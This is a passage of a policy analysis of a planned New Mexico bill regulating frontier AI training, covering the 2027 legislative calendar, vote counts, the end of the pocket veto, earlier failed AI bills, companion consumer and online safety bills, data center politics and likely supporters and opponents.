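
The case for state action is that there is no national rule. Brad Carson, who heads Americans for Responsible Innovation, a group that favors AI safeguards, calls state lawmakers a backstop for technology accountability while Congress has stalled, and says restricting them would be a "generational mistake". The labor federation AFL-CIO also opposes federal preemption of state AI laws. The public seems to favor more regulation at some level of government. In an Annenberg survey that Hendrix cites, 65% of Americans, including 53% of Republicans,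 said the government had done too little to regulate AI.

State laws can also give Congress something to copy. The FRONTIER Act's compute threshold and much of its definition of catastrophic risk come from the three states' laws. State laws were not the only pressure on Congress, though. According to the Institute for Law & AI, Trahan said she backed the June draft because of the hacking abilities of Anthropic's Mythos model.

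State frontier AI laws have differed little so far. Mondaq's *Illinois Imposes Transparency And Safety Obligations On Frontier AI Systems* describes the three existing laws as essentially a national framework. New Mexico's plan would be the first to depart substantially from it, so the objection that state laws create a patchwork is stronger against New Mexico than it was against Illinois.

The departure is easier to justify for some duties than for others. The 24-hour report would address a gap, since California did not consider even the Hugging Face attack reportable, and a brief notice takes a company little effort. A separate New Mexico format for the risk assessment is harder to justify when the same document could serve several states. The bill could accept an assessment that a developer had prepared for another government if it covered the same subjects. It could also let a federal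 reporting rule replace the state's if the federal rule were at least as strict, as existing state laws allow in some form.

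## What must happen before the bill becomes law?

A legislator must introduce the bill by February 18, 2027, and both chambers must pass the same text by noon on March 20. The new governor, Deb Haaland, must then sign it or let it become law without her signature. Haaland is a Democrat, as are Torrez, Serrato and the majority in each chamber. But Democrats also held the governorship and both chambers when the state's earlier AI bills failed, so party control does not guarantee passage.

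### The 2027 session

The legislative calendar *The First Session of the 58th Legislature* gives these dates:

| Date in 2027 | Step |
|---|---|
| January 4–15 | Members may file bills before the session |
| January 19, noon | The session opens |
| February 18 | Last day to introduce a bill |
| March 20, noon | The session ends |
| April 9 | Governor's deadline for bills that reach her at the end of the session |
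| June 18 | Most new laws take effect |

The public could see the text in early January if the sponsors file early, but might not see it until mid-February if they don't. The text could even appear after the February deadline, because legislative leaders usually introduce a few nearly empty placeholder bills that a committee can fill in later.

If the bill starts in the House, Speaker Javier Martínez will have a lot of influence over it. Martínez controls which bills move quickly and which stall in committee, Hendricks wrote in *Haaland won the election. Now, how will she govern?* (2026). House Democrats have chosen him to remain speaker, according to KSFR's *Democrats and Republicans announce leadership. Valuable painting of Lobo Peak resurfaces* (2026).

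A committee hears from the sponsor and the public. It can then approve the bill, amend it, replace it with a substitute or table it, which usually kills it. A bill that passes the House goes through the same steps in the Senate. If the Senate changes the text, the House has to accept the changes or negotiate a common version. A bill introduced on the last possible day would have only 30 days for all of this, on a subject most legislators have never had to consider.

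If every member votes, the bill needs 36 of the 70 votes in the House and 22 of the 42 in the Senate. Democrats will hold 47 House seats and 26 Senate seats, according to *House Democrats flip 4 GOP seats and head to the Roundhouse* (Davis, 2026). Without Republican support, the bill could lose up to 11 Democratic votes in the House but only four in the Senate and still pass.

### When the law would take effect

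Under the state constitution, most laws take effect 90 days after the session ends, according to NMOneSource's *Table of Adjournment*. An emergency clause would let the bill take effect as soon as the governor signed it, but the clause needs the support of two-thirds of each chamber. Democrats have exactly the 47 votes needed in the House, but only 26 of the 28 needed in the Senate.

The usual effective date of June 18 creates a small problem for the requirement to file before training. A company that wanted to start training that day would have to file by May 19, before the requirement or the office existed. The bill could avoid this by covering only training that starts on or after July 18. Either way, the law would come too late for the flagship training run that Anthropic has postponed to January 2027.

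The monitoring office would also need money. Hendricks reports that economists expect the state to have about $924 million in new money for the budget year starting in July 2027. An office of ten people costing $150,000 each would need $1.5 million a year. It would have to compete for funding with Haaland's plans for schools, health care and tax credits, but its cost is unlikely to determine whether the bill passes. Finding people who understand frontier training and will work for a state salary may be harder than funding the office.

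### A governor without a pocket veto

During the session, New Mexico's governor has three days, not counting Sundays, to veto a bill before it becomes law. For bills that arrive in the last three days of the session, the deadline is 20 days after the session ends. Until recently, a late bill died if the governor did nothing, which is called a pocket veto. Of the 160 bills vetoed from 2014 to 2024, 143 died that way, according to Hendricks (2026), in *New Mexico lawmakers get a paycheck, governor loses her pocket*.

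Voters abolished the pocket veto in November 2026 by 75% to 25%. A bill passed late in the session now becomes law if the governor does nothing, and every veto needs a written explanation. The New Mexico Secretary of State's *2026 General Election Voter Guide* (2026) says the explanation must be "substantive" and that a court might decide whether it is. Constitutional amendments take effect when voters approve them unless their text gives another date, so the new rule should apply to the 2027 session.

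This helps the frontier bill a little. Without it, a governor could easily reject a technical bill with wealthy opponents without giving a reason, especially if it arrived among dozens of others in the final days. Haaland would now have to state her objection, such as the cost, the risk of a lawsuit or the prospect of a federal law, and the sponsors could address it in a later session.

The legislature probably could not override a veto by the governor. Davis writes that House Democrats have enough votes to override one, but the Senate would also have to agree. If all 42 senators voted, Senate Democrats would need two Republicans to join them.

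### Why the 2026 session was harder

New Mexico's legislature meets for 60 days in odd-numbered years and 30 days in even-numbered years. The 30-day sessions are mainly for the budget, and legislators can take up most other subjects only if the governor puts them on the "call", the list of topics she allows. In January 2026, KUNM called Governor Michelle Lujan Grisham's approval the biggest hurdle for that year's AI bills. Torrez and Serrato had spoken to her and were optimistic.

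The 2026 session was also shorter. It opened on January 20, and members had until February 4 to introduce bills and until February 19 to pass them, according to *The Second Session of the 57th Legislature*. In 2027 the sponsors don't need the governor's permission to have the bill heard, and they have twice as long to introduce it and to pass it.

If the bill fails in March, its next regular chance will be the 30-day session of 2028, but legislators could consider it then only if Haaland put it on the agenda. If it did not pass in that session, the sponsors would have to wait until 2029.

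The same schedule makes it hard to correct a law that passes. Torrez expects the framework to change as the technology advances, but he said on October 1 that lawmakers already know enough about the potential harms to act, KANW reported. Suppose the bill copied the threshold of 10^26 operations, and developers then trained most of their best models with less. The legislature could not change the number in a regular session until 2029 unless the governor agreed to reopen the subject in 2028. The drafters could avoid this by letting the monitoring office adjust the threshold by rule, within limits the legislature sets.

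### What happened to earlier AI bills

Torrez and Serrato's last AI bill, House Bill 141, failed in the 2026 session. KANW does not give a reason. The governor's call may have been an obstacle, but the text published by the New Mexico Legislature also gave many different companies a reason to oppose the bill:

- AI services with more than two million monthly users in the United States would have had to put hidden markers in the images, audio and video they generated, and offer a free tool for reading them.
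- Social media platforms, file-sharing sites and search engines of the same size would have had to preserve those markers and answer requests to remove deceptive content within 72 hours.
- Makers of cameras, phones and voice recorders would have had to build a marker into new devices from 2028.

The bill would also have let victims of deceptive content sue whoever spread it, if that person knew or recklessly ignored that it was likely to cause harm. Damages would have been at least $1,000 per view, so a fake video with 50,000 views could have cost the person who posted it $50 million.

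The frontier bill would affect far fewer companies. Phone makers and search companies would have no reason to fight it unless they also trained frontier models or owned data centers in the state. But the companies it does cover are among the richest in the world, and they follow state AI legislation closely.

The failure of two AI bills in 2025 is a more serious warning. House Bill 60 dealt with AI systems that help make important decisions about people, and House Bill 401 with AI-generated content. Neither became law, even though the session lasted 60 days and the sponsors did not need the governor's permission. A longer session therefore removes an obstacle that the frontier bill would have faced in 2026, but that may not be enough for it to pass. In January 2026, KUNM reported that New Mexico still had only one law on the use of AI, which requires a clear disclaimer on political advertising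 made with it.

None of these bills dealt with the training of frontier models, so they are only rough evidence about this one. They also came before the public knew about the attempt on the university's library or the attack on Hugging Face.

HB 141 may be more useful as a guide to how the sponsors draft bills. It defined covered companies by their number of users, which suggests the frontier bill will also have a more precise definition than "the most cutting-edge version of the technology". It let the attorney general write rules and demand documents or sworn answers before filing a lawsuit. A similar power in the frontier bill would let Torrez require the kind of information he asked OpenAI to provide voluntarily in October. HB 141 also allowed private lawsuits, which the officials have not mentioned for the frontier bill.

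### After the November election

Haaland defeated the Republican Gregg Hull for governor on November 3 with 57.2% of the vote in unofficial results, according to KUNM's *Deb Haaland wins landmark victory as first Native American woman governor* (2026). She takes office on January 1, less than three weeks before the session opens. Torrez won re-election as attorney general over the Republican Samuel Kane, according to KRWG's *Democrats across the country and in New Mexico celebrate wins* (2026).

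Serrato was seeking re-election to the House from District 45, according to Ballotpedia's *Linda Serrato*. An attorney general can write and promote legislation but cannot introduce it, so if Serrato did not return to the House, Torrez would need another legislator to sponsor the bill.

The election strengthened the Democrats only slightly. They won 47 House seats, up from 44 in 2024, and their Senate majority is still 26 to 16, as Ballotpedia's *2026 New Mexico legislative session* shows. The change of governor probably matters more. Haaland appeared with Torrez and Serrato on September 23 to announce their two other technology bills, and she campaigned on stopping landlords from using AI to raise rents. This suggests that she would be sympathetic to the frontier bill, but it is not a promise to sign it. KANW's report of the October 1 announcement mentions only Torrez and Serrato as its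 backers.

### The two companion bills

The bills from September will be before the same legislature. Besides raising penalties, the Consumer Protection and Fair Pricing Act would regulate "personalized pricing", in which a company uses AI to offer different customers different prices. It would also ban manipulative designs, such as a countdown clock on an online shopping cart, and prohibit landlords from using AI to set different rates for different prospective tenants.

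The Online Safety and Accountability Act would require products for young users to have a chronological feed, a default two-hour daily limit, and automatic blocks on profiles that show signs of grooming or sexual extortion. KANW reports that the bill would also bar AI chatbots from sexualizing children, claiming to hold a professional license, or steering young users away from behavioral health care.

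These bills could help the frontier bill by making AI a major theme of the session, but they could also compete with it. Serrato planned to sponsor both, and each will need committee time, witnesses and negotiations with industry. A legislator can more easily explain to voters why a chatbot should not pretend to be a therapist than why a company in California should send the state a document 30 days before a training run. If the sponsors had to choose, the frontier bill would probably be the easiest to postpone.

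Social media companies would also lobby over the online safety bill, and some of them, including Meta, train large AI models. Those companies might offer to accept one bill in return for changes to the other.

### Data centers in the same session

Haaland has promised an executive order to stop new large-scale data centers while the legislature writes rules for them, according to Bowling (2026) in *New Mexico Gov. Lujan Grisham, Gov.-elect Haaland begin transfer of power*. The legislature will therefore have to consider data centers whether or not it takes up the frontier bill.

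The sponsors could keep the duty to report "anomalous" usage in the frontier bill, or move it to a data center bill that the governor has asked for. The duty might have a better chance of passing there, and the frontier bill would have fewer opponents. But a data center bill could become a long fight over construction, power and local revenue, and few people would pay attention to the wording of a technical reporting duty.

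A moratorium on new projects would probably not stop Project Jupiter, whose buildings were nearly complete in October. In that case, the reporting duty would still cover at least one very large site.

Public opinion seems to favor rules of some kind. Gabe Sanchez, a political scientist at the University of New Mexico, said voters had sent a mandate that data centers are "not something that's highly popular", according to KUNM's *Haaland makes history as the first Native woman governor* (2026). But people can dislike a data center near their home without having a view on risk assessments for AI models.

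### Supporters and likely opponents

The public case for the bill so far comes mainly from its sponsors. KANW's report of the announcement quotes only Torrez and Serrato. They consulted experts at Berkeley and Stanford, but those experts have not necessarily endorsed the bill, and neither university has to defend it in committee. One outside group, Mothers Against Media Addiction, supported the sponsors' previous bill, HB 141, according to New Mexico Political Report's *NM lawmakers propose AI Accountability Act to combat deepfakes and synthetic media* (2026). The group was concerned about children and families, so it seems a more natural ally for the online safety bill.

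OpenAI's positions elsewhere suggest that it would accept some parts of the plan and resist others. It has endorsed the framework shared by California, New York and Illinois, and it asked California to require more monitoring of models during training and testing. It would find it hard to object to incident reporting in principle. It would have more reason to oppose the filing before training and the data center alerts, which depart from the shared framework.

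Oracle might have to report on its own customer, so it would probably want a short list of reportable events and protection from lawsuits over alerts it sends in good faith. Civil liberties groups could object to the reporting requirement if the alerts revealed anything about what users ask a model.

The University of New Mexico would be a valuable witness because it could tell a committee when it learned of the probes, what its investigation cost and whether an earlier warning would have changed anything. Its testimony could also hurt the bill, since the university has found no damage, and a skeptical legislator might ask why seven failed requests for a photograph call for a new state office. The sponsors would do better to use the Hugging Face and Australian Medicare portal cases as evidence of serious harm, and the library case to show that New Mexico cannot count on a developer to warn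 it.
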